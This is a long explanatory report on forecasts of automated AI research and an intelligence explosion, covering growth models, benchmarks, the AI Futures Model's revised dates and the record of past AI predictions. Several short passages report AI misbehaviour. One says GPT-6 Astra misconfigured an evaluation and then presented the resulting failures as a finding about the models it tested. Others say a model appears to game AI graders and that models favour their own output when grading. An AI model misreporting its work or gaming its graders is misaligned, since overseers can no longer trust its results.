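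Nobody has measured how fast the limit is rising. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same research problem and a fixed amount of time, to see when extra agents start duplicating each other's work. AI agents may be far easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with identical knowledge and share every result, but identical agents may also have the same blind spots.

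### Training each new model from scratch

Some improvements, such as better tools and cheaper inference, can help an existing model immediately. Others require a new model, and training one takes about three months. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that retraining would delay an explosion but not prevent it.

The argument depends on how many times software quality must double before the pace of progress doubles. Forethought's rough central estimate is five. To double the pace of the whole cycle, developers must also halve the training time. They can use one doubling of training efficiency to train an equally good model in half the time, instead of a better model in the same time. The cycle then needs six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

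Retraining delays faster explosions by a larger proportion. With Chan and colleagues' values for the growth equation, the pace doubles after about 2.6 doublings of software quality. Retraining adds one more doubling, so acceleration takes about 40% longer. If the pace doubled after only one doubling of software quality, retraining would make acceleration take twice as long.

That calculation assumes training runs get shorter as automation gradually speeds up research. Forethought also modeled a sudden transition, in which training still takes 30 or 100 days when AI fully automates research. Software progress begins at roughly ten times today's pace, and half of the computing power goes to retraining. The table shows how many months pass before the model reaches infinity. The last row also assumes a faster starting pace.

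| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | 30-day initial training run | 100-day initial training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long in these cases. Forethought concludes that the explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months if training still takes about three months at the start, unless improvements that need no retraining are large. Even with this delay, a takeoff could still happen within two years in most of these cases.

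Both calculations assume that developers can keep shortening training runs by making them more efficient. The sequential work Trammell describes limits how much shorter the runs can get, because a run that needs half as much computation does not necessarily finish in half the time.

Starting at the pace in the table also means assuming that much of the problem with experiments is already solved. In Greenblatt's model, software research becomes ten times as fast at fixed computing power only if labor uplift reaches about 66. With equal weights and σ at 0.7, no amount of labor would produce a tenfold speedup. Ord suggests requiring companies to report how long their improvement cycles take, especially for initial training and reinforcement learning. These reports would show whether training runs are getting shorter before AI takes over the research.

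## From automated AI research to ability at everything else

Even if a company overcomes every obstacle described so far and builds a SAR, reaching TED-AI means mastering other expert work, most of which has nothing to do with AI. The claim that skepticism will soon be obsolete depends on this last step, because without TED-AI, skeptics in law or medicine could still be right about their own fields.

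### One more milestone or a different problem

According to Tadepalli, the AI Futures Project's model treats TED-AI as just another milestone in AI research, so anything that speeds up the research also brings TED-AI closer. Mowshowitz likewise reasons that a company with a SAR can use it to build better AIs, and that TED-AI soon follows.

Models tend to do badly in a field when they have too little data from it or no good way to grade their attempts, and AI researchers work on both problems. A SAR could write simulators, design better graders and look for algorithms that learn from fewer examples. People become competent lawyers after a few years of reading and practice, with far less text than today's models train on. If a SAR found an algorithm that learned as efficiently as people do, the shortage of data from other fields would matter much less.

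Skeptics answer that some of the missing information does not exist in any data center. Someone has to try a new drug, a negotiating strategy or a school curriculum on actual people, and the results may take years. A better researcher learns more from each result but still has to wait for it. Results can also be hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) points out that routine biology involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which benchmarks built from published figures may miss.

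This argument is stronger against superhuman science than against TED-AI. To match the best cancer specialists, an AI needs to know what they know, which doesn't require running new drug trials. Much of that knowledge is in textbooks, journals and patient records. Specialists learned the rest from years of seeing how their own patients fared, and often nobody wrote it down. The two sides disagree mainly about how much of an expert's skill is unwritten, and whether an AI could work it out from everything else.

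METR's findings about Anthropic do not help to settle whether TED-AI would soon follow a SAR. The chance of TED-AI by some date is the chance that a SAR arrives in time, multiplied by the chance that TED-AI then follows soon enough. A forecaster who puts these at 30% and 40% gets 12%, while a skeptic who puts them at 30% and 5% gets 1.5%. If both raise the chance of a SAR to 60% after reading METR's report, their totals double to 24% and 3%. The two still differ by a factor of eight, because they have learned nothing about the chance that TED-AI follows. This is Tadepalli's main objection to the forecasts for 2027, apart from doubts about how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI labor. Tadepalli finds it plausible that hard-to-grade tasks will hold AI back, but has not thought about the question enough to take a firm position.

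Faster AI research would be evidence about AI's ability in other fields if AI were contributing judgment that those fields also need. METR found little such judgment from AI at Anthropic, where the most important parts of model training still depended on people.

### Why checkable tasks improve fastest

Reinforcement learning depends on grading a model's many attempts at a task, so it works best when grading is fast, cheap and accurate. A program can often test a piece of code in seconds. If lawyers spent half an hour grading each of a million draft contracts, they would need 250 work-years.

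Models have come far on problems with verifiable answers. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 98% of 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics for less than $3 each, when a typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. Claude Fable 5.2 took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check step by step, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

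Ability is somewhat uneven even among checkable subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that the model scores 170 on the mathematics version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and 164 on the software version. At the index's recent pace of about 15 points a year, that gap equals roughly five months of progress.

Developers can also have one AI grade another on tasks that no program can check. This is cheap, but the graded model may learn to get high marks instead of doing the job well. GPT-6.2 Astra may be an example. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that it seems very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly.

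### Freelance projects and office work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) shows that models are making progress on work that people have to judge. They would make little progress on it if training on checkable tasks improved only those tasks. The benchmark contains 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether its work is at least as good as the professional's.

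In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In 46% of the failures the work was below professional standard, and in 36% it was incomplete or malformed. About a year later, according to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3% at high effort, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each managed about 21%.

The odds of success therefore rose 27-fold, from about 1:39 to 7:10. Another 27-fold rise would bring the success rate to 95%. The odds may not keep growing this fast, since the remaining projects are presumably harder. But the rise so far is strong evidence against the view that AI improves only at tasks that can be graded automatically.

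The index leaves out projects that require teamwork or discussion with a client, so it tests whether an agent can carry out a job that somebody else has already defined. It is also weak evidence about ability at the most demanding professional work. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report in *GDPx* that the best model scored 12% on a benchmark of eleven valuable fields, including law, biology and chip design. That score is low, but it could rise, as the earlier 2.5% did.

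Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October 2026 round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data center research, and study planning. Each model got its own workspace, about as much background information as a new employee would get, and one attempt without human help.

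In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average score of 65%. Epoch graded the results against the standard it sets for employees, so a score of 100% would mean a model could safely automate the task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. GPT-6 Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models.

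*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) tested six newer models in November. None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analyzing a data center. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though they score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Good benchmark scores evidently do not guarantee good office work. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a bad sign for any plan to have models grade their own training.

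An average of 82% is further from full automation than it sounds. If a task had 20 requirements and a model met each one independently 82% of the time, it would meet all 20 in only about 2% of attempts. It would need to meet each requirement about 97% of the time to succeed in half its attempts. By the same arithmetic, though, success could rise very quickly once a model gets above 90% on each requirement.

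The finding that no model passed any task also slightly understates what the models can do, because Epoch removes tasks that they master. It dropped a chart-making task after Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try, and it now partly automates that work. The eleven tasks also come from one small research organization, so they are a narrow sample of the economy.

### Judging what is worth doing

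Safety research includes both measurable and unmeasurable work, so the two can be compared within one field. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI agents to reduce ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, that public benchmarks can measure. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

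*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which safety research is worth doing. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. In the test, a model sees 92 pairs of proposals that researchers scored with strong confidence and at least two points apart, and has to pick the one they preferred in each pair.

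Baig and colleagues estimate that an independent human judge would agree with the researchers' choice about 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. With only 92 pairs, someone flipping a coin would usually score between 40% and 60%, so the test barely shows that Fable 5 has any of this judgment, though it does show that Fable 5 does worse than people. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

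Part of the gap may come from how the test presents the proposals. When two proposals respond to the same question, models seem to put too much weight on how directly each one answers it. Fable 5 scored 69% on a separate set of 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. The experts' judgments are also an imperfect standard, since their estimated agreement was only 53% before the discussions and the filtering for confidence.

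Models do much better at choosing experiments once somebody has chosen the problem. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research problems. The models only designed experiments and interpreted results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments, so programming skill did not affect the comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert on each problem (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

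This advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. If the advantage carries over to real laboratories, it would ease the shortage of computing power for experiments. But the models' final scores kept doubling only about every 14.6 months. The test also measures success by a score, which many research questions do not have.

*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar pattern in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

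A SAR would have to close this gap, because its definition includes skill at setting research directions. If one is built, AI will have learned at least one kind of judgment that is hard to grade automatically, which would be a reason to expect it to learn others. That inference is uncertain, because AI researchers can find out within weeks or months whether a direction was good by training a model and testing it. A SAR might owe its judgment to that feedback, whereas people who choose drug targets or foreign policies wait much longer to learn whether they chose well.

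### Whether slow adoption would matter

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both computer scientists, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that ability is often not what limits a technology's effects. Developers have to turn a method into useful products, and organizations have to change how they work before they benefit. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread too, and to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. In *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025), they add that no threshold of ability will bring sudden economic effects.

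*A Guide to Understanding AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes deployment from diffusion. A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but people change their habits much more slowly. In August 2025, almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, its chief executive Sam Altman said that fewer than 1% of free ChatGPT users had been using such models on a given day.

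Automating research inside an AI company doesn't depend on any of this, because the only adopter needed is the company itself, which builds the technology and can reorganize around it at will. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, notes that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding has risen sharply. Companies might not even release their best systems. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 17 expected advanced research AI to be increasingly reserved for companies' or governments' own use. The most common reasons were that a release would help competitors and that customers would use up scarce computing power.

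The reply is convincing about the research loop, with two qualifications. First, AI companies still need revenue from customers to pay for chips. One startup founder told Field and colleagues that the labs have to raise another $20 billion every year, which means showing investors growing revenue. Second, if skill in law or medicine depends on feedback from real cases, a company may need people in those fields to use its AI before that AI can become TED-AI. In that case, slow adoption would also slow the AI's improvement.

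If TED-AI arrived anyway, the comparison with electricity might be misleading. Factory owners had to rebuild their plants around electric motors, but an AI that can do any remote job could take over the tasks and software of the employee it replaces. Epoch's results suggest that adoption is slow today partly because AI is not capable enough. A person still has to check and repair work that meets 65% of an employer's requirements, and Hong and colleagues expect employers to hand over more tasks as AI meets the full standard. Laws and liability would remain obstacles. For example, a hospital would still need a doctor if a regulator required a doctor's signature on prescriptions.

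## How forecasters combine these estimates into a date

To name a year, a forecaster has to combine estimates of task length, uplift, diminishing returns and chip supply. The best-known attempt is the AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025 to replace the model behind *AI 2027*. The group has data for some of the model's inputs and guesses the rest.

### From automated programming to takeoff

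The model divides a leading AI company's progress into three stages. In the first, AI learns to do all of the company's programming. The forecasters estimate how much effective compute such an AI would need, and the model calculates when the company will reach that amount. The date depends on how fast the company adds chips and staff and on how much AI speeds up research in the meantime. The forecasters expect the growth in chips and staff to slow down.

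In the second stage, AI acquires research taste. Automated programming lets the company prepare experiments much faster, but chips still limit how many it can run, so choosing better experiments becomes more important. Lifland's median assumption is that a top researcher gets four times as much value from each experiment as a median one. An AI that matches the top researcher is a SAR. The time from AC to SAR depends on how much taste AI has when it becomes an AC and how quickly taste improves as effective compute grows. Kokotajlo estimates this rate at 3 on the model's scale, and Lifland estimates it at 2.3.

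The third stage is takeoff. AI researchers improve the software, and better software gives them better taste. The forecasters check whether this loop would accelerate if taste were the only thing improving. If it did, each doubling of research speed would take less time than the last. With Lifland's inputs from December 2025, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last in the median case, so the loop slows. The doublings get shorter in 38% of simulations. In 17%, they shorten at least as sharply as in the model behind *AI 2027*, where each took about 70% as long as the one before. The company also keeps adding chips, so takeoff can be faster than it would be from better taste alone.

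The model handles premise 4 most crudely. It tracks ability at AI research in detail, then converts that into ability at everything else using a rule the group calls very rough.

The forecasters give each uncertain input a range of values. A computer picks a value from every range, simulates the coming years and records when AI reaches each milestone. It repeats this many times, and the spread of the resulting dates is the model's forecast.

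The forecasters then adjust the forecast by hand. In December, the model's median date for an AC with Lifland's inputs was late 2030. Lifland moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes and shortages of training data. In August 2026, according to Lifland and colleagues, a third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, thought the model was overconfident and cut the chance of an AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. Undiscovered mistakes are a reasonable worry, since until August the model had left out the time it takes to retrain AI with better algorithms. Including it slowed takeoff somewhat.

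### Why a 2027 scenario was not a 2027 median

Lifland's December forecast gave a 10% chance of an AC by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. Half of the probability falls in the first six and a half years, and the next 40% is spread over more than fifty. With a long tail like this, the most likely date (the mode) can be much earlier than the median. For example, a lognormal curve (a common choice for waiting times) with the same 10% and 50% dates peaks in October 2027, almost five years before its median.

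Writing a scenario one step at a time, as Kokotajlo and colleagues did, can make the forecast date even earlier. Suppose a scenario has six steps, each most likely to take two months but could take a year. If the writer gives each step its most likely duration, the scenario will span one year, but in reality a few steps would probably take longer.

When the December model came out, The Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) complained of substantial errors in this and other coverage. The group's forecasts had moved later, but its original medians were already later than 2027.

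Medians can also make two forecasters seem further apart about an early arrival than they are. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues reported Kokotajlo's median for an AC as November 2027 and Lifland's as January 2030. But Kokotajlo gave an AC a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027, and Lifland gave it the same chance by June 2027. They disagreed far more about how long it might take otherwise, with 90% dates of April 2030 and October 2070. A government preparing for an early arrival could treat the two forecasts as almost the same.

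### Five forecasts in nineteen months

The table shows the group's median dates. The April 2025 date is for a superhuman coder, not an AC.

| Forecast made | AC | SAR | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lifland: 2030 | – | First forecast |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo: late 2029; Lifland: mid-2032 | – | A new model in which early AI assistance helps less |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo: mid-2028; Lifland: mid-2030 | – | Faster growth in task length; Claude Opus 4.6 |
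| August 2026 | Kokotajlo: November 2027; Halstead: January 2029; Lifland: January 2030 | Kokotajlo: end of 2028 | Two new methods, based on uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | No later than the SAR | All authors: 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

Most of the change in December came from correcting the model, not from new evidence about AI. With Lifland's median inputs, the predicted date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the new one. About two of those five years came from giving less weight to AI assistance before that milestone. The old model left out the growing difficulty of finding ideas and, partly because of a bug, made AI assistance increase too quickly. Three other changes each added about a year: assuming slower growth in chips and staff, counting the computing power needed for experiments, and updating estimates of other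 inputs.

New evidence mattered more in 2026. In April, the AI Futures Project moved its medians for both an AC and TED-AI about a year and a half earlier. By August, Lifland's AC median was back in the same year as the original forecast, though an AC is a slightly easier milestone than the one in that forecast.

Kokotajlo also set the August date one month earlier than the model's estimate, because progress since April 2025 had run at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, had earlier used a pace of 65%, which would put the scenario's takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029.

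### The November update

In their November update, Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's findings that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. METR's own figures give about the same result. The measured pace was 1.9, and AI accounted for 80% of the extra 0.9, so its effect was 1 plus 0.72. With the same share, METR's low and high figures for the pace, 1.3 and 3, would put AI's effect at 1.2 and 2.6. In Greenblatt's model, a 1.7-fold pace requires a labor uplift of about 3.7 if computing power for experiments stays on its old trend.

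Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets, the August version of the AI Futures Model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. Kokotajlo's August estimates implied a coding uplift of about 2.5 by mid-November. Even if that uplift applied to all research work, Greenblatt's model would convert it into a progress multiplier of only 1.4. The December corrections may also have weakened the effect of early AI assistance too much. The team looked for its mistake but reached no strong conclusion.

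The measurement could also be wrong. A 4% chance is odds of 1 to 24, so just to reach 50%, someone who fully trusted the model would need evidence 24 times as likely if the speed-up was at least 1.7 as if it was smaller. METR's estimate is probably weaker evidence than that, because its range of plausible values is wide. The forecasters had good reasons not to fully trust the 4%, since they knew how much of the model was guesswork, but those reasons also apply to the dates the model produced in November.

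If Tadepalli is right about experimental compute, Anthropic's acceleration may not have been a surprise. The AI Futures Model counts chips separately from AI labor. On Tadepalli's estimate, AI labor caused only 44% of the acceleration, so AI labor alone would make progress about 1.4 times as fast. Kokotajlo's August inputs implied roughly the same speedup.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn the 1.7 and related data into a date for a SAR.

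| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Research taste keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index keeps adding more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Automation of research tasks at Anthropic continues on trend | Late 2027 |
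| Tom Davidson's simple model, if software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Self-reported labor uplift keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The taste extrapolation gives a date in 2027 without assuming that progress speeds up any further. It is the strongest part of the case for an early SAR because it does not depend on a feedback loop. It does assume that progress continues at its recent pace, and that AI's taste is already good enough for a year of such progress to close the gap with the best researchers.

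The filtered model gives the earliest date. The team kept the model and its input ranges but discarded every simulation in which AI was not yet speeding up progress about 1.7-fold, then took the median date of the rest. Few simulations remained, and they share some unusual features. In the median remaining simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026.

Halstead cited preliminary findings that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste on tasks with checkable results, but the same model scored near chance at picking the better of two safety proposals in a test by Baig, Joren and Benton.

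Requiring the simulations to match a second estimate, a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, moved the predicted dates later. An increase from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November means that the part above 1 doubled every 3.3 months. In most of the simulations that matched only the November figure, AI's effect was growing even faster.

The methods are not independent, because most start from data about Anthropic. An error in METR's estimate or in Anthropic's surveys would therefore move several dates at once. Mowshowitz agrees that forecasts should move earlier but thinks some people are overreacting. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a similar speedup for months, so in his view people should have already made much of this adjustment before METR's report appeared.

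All these dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development. The group made this condition explicit only in August. Before then, its supplementary material implied that the forecasts allowed for a slowdown, but some forecasters had assumed there would be none. The condition can make a large difference. Someone who gives a SAR in 2027 a 60% chance if nobody slows down, and thinks there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it, should give it only a 42% chance overall. In the same post, Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause, which would make the condition false.

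### A simpler model

Kwa built a much simpler model in February 2026, which METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* describes. It has 8 adjustable inputs, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Its main equation is a version of the growth equation for research:

dS/dt = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β).

S is the efficiency of AI software, L is the human research staff, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so they finish the whole job twice as fast when f is 50% and 100 times as fast when f is 99%. The exponents α and ζ measure how much labor and computing power help, and β has the same meaning as in the original growth equation.

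As effective compute grows, f rises along an S-shaped curve. Raising f from 50% to 73% requires between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. Each further increase by the same factor multiplies the odds, f ÷ (1 − f), by 2.7.

Central values for the inputs give a date close to the model's. Kwa assumed that AI could do between 25% and 50% of research tasks in January 2026. At 37.5%, the odds are 0.6. They have to rise to 99 for AI to reach 99% of tasks, which takes 5.1 steps that each multiply the odds by 2.7. If each step requires 17 times the effective compute, and effective compute grows 13-fold a year (5-fold from software and 2.6-fold from chips), each step takes 1.1 years and AI reaches 99% in the autumn of 2031. The model's median is late 2032, partly because Kwa assumes that growth in chips and staff slows after 2029.

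The table lists the main differences between the two models.

| | AI Futures Model | Kwa's model |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation | The curve for coding levels off at 105%, so AI can do all of it | AI approaches 100% but never reaches it |
| Task length | Helps to set the AC date, and can grow superexponentially | Not used |
| Research taste | A separate skill that drives takeoff | Not separate from other research work |
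| Extra work on one task making up for too little on another | Possible to a small degree | Impossible |
| Labor and computing power | Somewhat harder to substitute for each other | Easier to substitute (σ = 1) |

All but the last of these choices generally make Kwa's dates later. Kwa deliberately made several of them conservative, but the model still gives an early date because software and chips keep improving quickly. In most simulations, research output in 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times its present level. Much of that growth comes from chips. At the middle of Kwa's ranges, α is about 0.21, so a hundredfold gain in labor makes research only about 2.6 times as fast.

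Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone slows it down. Kwa got a later date only by assuming both slow automation and steeply rising difficulty. The conclusion depends on the assumed ranges, which Kwa calls educated guesses, and the whole project took about 15 hours. Both models also assume a fairly smooth link between effective compute and the share of real work that AI can do. Naam's comparison of benchmarks with work inside OpenAI and Google suggests this link is weaker than benchmarks imply.

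Whether METR's November findings change the simpler model's forecast depends on Anthropic's experimental compute. With the central values above, labor uplift rises from 1.6 in January 2026 to about 2.3 in November. In Greenblatt's model, a 1.7-fold speed-up requires an uplift of about 2 if Anthropic increased experimental compute in proportion to the speed-up, which would leave the forecast for 2032 roughly unchanged. If experimental compute stayed on trend, uplift has reached 3.7, and automation is advancing twice as fast as Kwa's central values imply. At that rate, automation would reach 99% in late 2028.

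### Where the wider disagreement comes from

In November 2026, Dwarkesh Patel interviewed several people about their forecasts. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, estimated the chance of superintelligence within a year. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo compared forecasts with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind.

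Two founders of DeepMind also gave dates that autumn. Digg reported Shane Legg's forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026), and The Free Press Journal reported Demis Hassabis's in *'It's Soon'* (2026). The latest dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which polled a panel in April and May. Superforecasters are people with excellent records in forecasting contests.

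| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Mowshowitz | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano | AI much better than people at almost everything | About one third within a year |
| Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Erdil | AI far better than people, through a software explosion | 10–20% within three years |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
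| Legg | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| Panel of experts | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 |
| Superforecasters | The same | Median 2047 |

Some of these forecasts disagree less than their dates suggest. Erdil's 2040 is a median for full automation, while Kokotajlo's 2027 is a date for automated AI research. When Patel asked both about a software explosion in the next three years, Erdil gave it 10–20% and Kokotajlo more than 50%, so their odds still differ by a factor of at least four. Erdil doubts premise 3 because he thinks there is too little evidence that better AI could keep accelerating research with a fixed supply of chips and data. But both agreed that even the lower figure is high enough that governments need a plan.

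The wording of a milestone can move a date by decades even when the same people answer. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation. The second milestone should follow soon after the first, since an occupation consists of tasks. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents were reacting to the phrasing instead of working from a consistent view.

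How much the choice of milestone matters also depends on the speed of takeoff. If a SAR leads to TED-AI within months, every milestone in the table will be reached at about the same time, so people who expect a fast takeoff don't need to be precise about which one they mean. If takeoff is slow, the milestones could be decades apart, and Erdil's forecast of 2040 and Kwa's of 2032 could both be right.

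The panel disagrees with the AI Futures Project by about twenty years, and different milestones do not explain its later dates. The panel's milestone is close to TED-AI. It is easier in that AI has to beat 90th-percentile professionals instead of top experts, but harder in that it includes every mainly non-physical occupation, whereas the formal test for TED-AI covers 95% of remote jobs. The panel answered before METR's assessment and may have changed its estimates since. But its medians assume that the milestone arrives this century, which makes them earlier than they would otherwise be.

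Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, 17 of whom described much the same path, in which AI first helps with programming, then takes over parts of research and finally runs whole research projects. They disagreed about when this would happen and what would follow, and the academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading AI companies.

Company researchers can see unreleased models and how their colleagues use them, which should improve their forecasts of premises 1 and 2. They have no such advantage on premise 4, because the missing information there is about law, medicine and other people's work. The sample probably also leans towards people who take the subject seriously, since Field and colleagues recruited some of them because they had published on self-improving AI, and only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to talk.

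## How past forecasts of rapid progress have scored

Researchers have forecast human-level AI since the 1950s. Nobody has built it yet, so every forecast whose date has passed was wrong. Recent forecasts are easier to learn from because many concern smaller steps only a year or two away, such as test scores and revenue. Even people who expected rapid progress were often too cautious about those steps.

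### Early dates for human-level AI

In a 1957 talk Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said that machines could already think, learn and create. He predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. According to Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, such optimism arose partly because early researchers expected to find out within a few years how people think. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work a man can do", according to AGIRecord, a website that collects dated claims about AI. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

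The inventor Ray Kurzweil has made far more predictions than either, and has claimed that 86% of them were accurate. A widely read article broke this down as 115 correct predictions out of 147, plus 12 that were off by only a year or two. In *Futurist predictions*, Dan Luu checked the list that the article cited and found that 7% of the predictions were accurate.

Luu attributes Kurzweil's errors to a habit of assuming that growth in almost any field will be exponential or faster, based on the shape of the curve and without regard to what causes the growth. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within a decade, at which point people's remaining life expectancy would stop shrinking. The actual rise was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and it was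 not accelerating. By 2016, 15 years after the prediction, Kurzweil had moved the date back 18 years, from 2011 to 2029. Kurzweil also predicted that growth in computer performance would keep accelerating, at a time when chip engineers generally expected the recent acceleration to be temporary.

Other graders have been kinder. *Assessing Kurzweil* notes that these were not yes-or-no predictions, so getting even 30% right would be much better than chance. It calls Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment. The gap between the verdicts shows how much the grading of loosely worded predictions depends on judgment.

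*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 257 AI predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. The dates were often fifty years apart, and 34 of them were 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and their dates had been about as far ahead as those in the other predictions. The paper found little support for the popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

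Armstrong and Sotala's most striking result, that experts' predictions look just like other people's, was a mistake. Grace (2016) pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public database did not record who was an expert. The two had apparently used a column showing whether a prediction relied on expert authority, which put Kurzweil, I. J. Good and several others in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by who had made them.

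| Who made the prediction | Share expecting AI in 10–25 years | Share expecting it in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but the difference makes sense, because people who think AGI is near are more likely to work on it. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimated that this kind of selection moves a group's median date about two decades earlier, and that a bias toward publishing optimistic dates accounts for less than another decade. Many of today's fast-takeoff forecasters are similarly selected, but unlike most of their predecessors, they give dates only a few years away, so their forecasts will soon prove right or wrong.

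### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* makes many dated numerical predictions, so graders can score it with a pace multiplier, which is actual progress divided by the progress predicted for the same period. For example, it predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, so the pace multiplier was about 0.2.

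Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's 2025 predictions in February 2026 and put the overall pace at about 65%. The individual results varied widely:

- OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.
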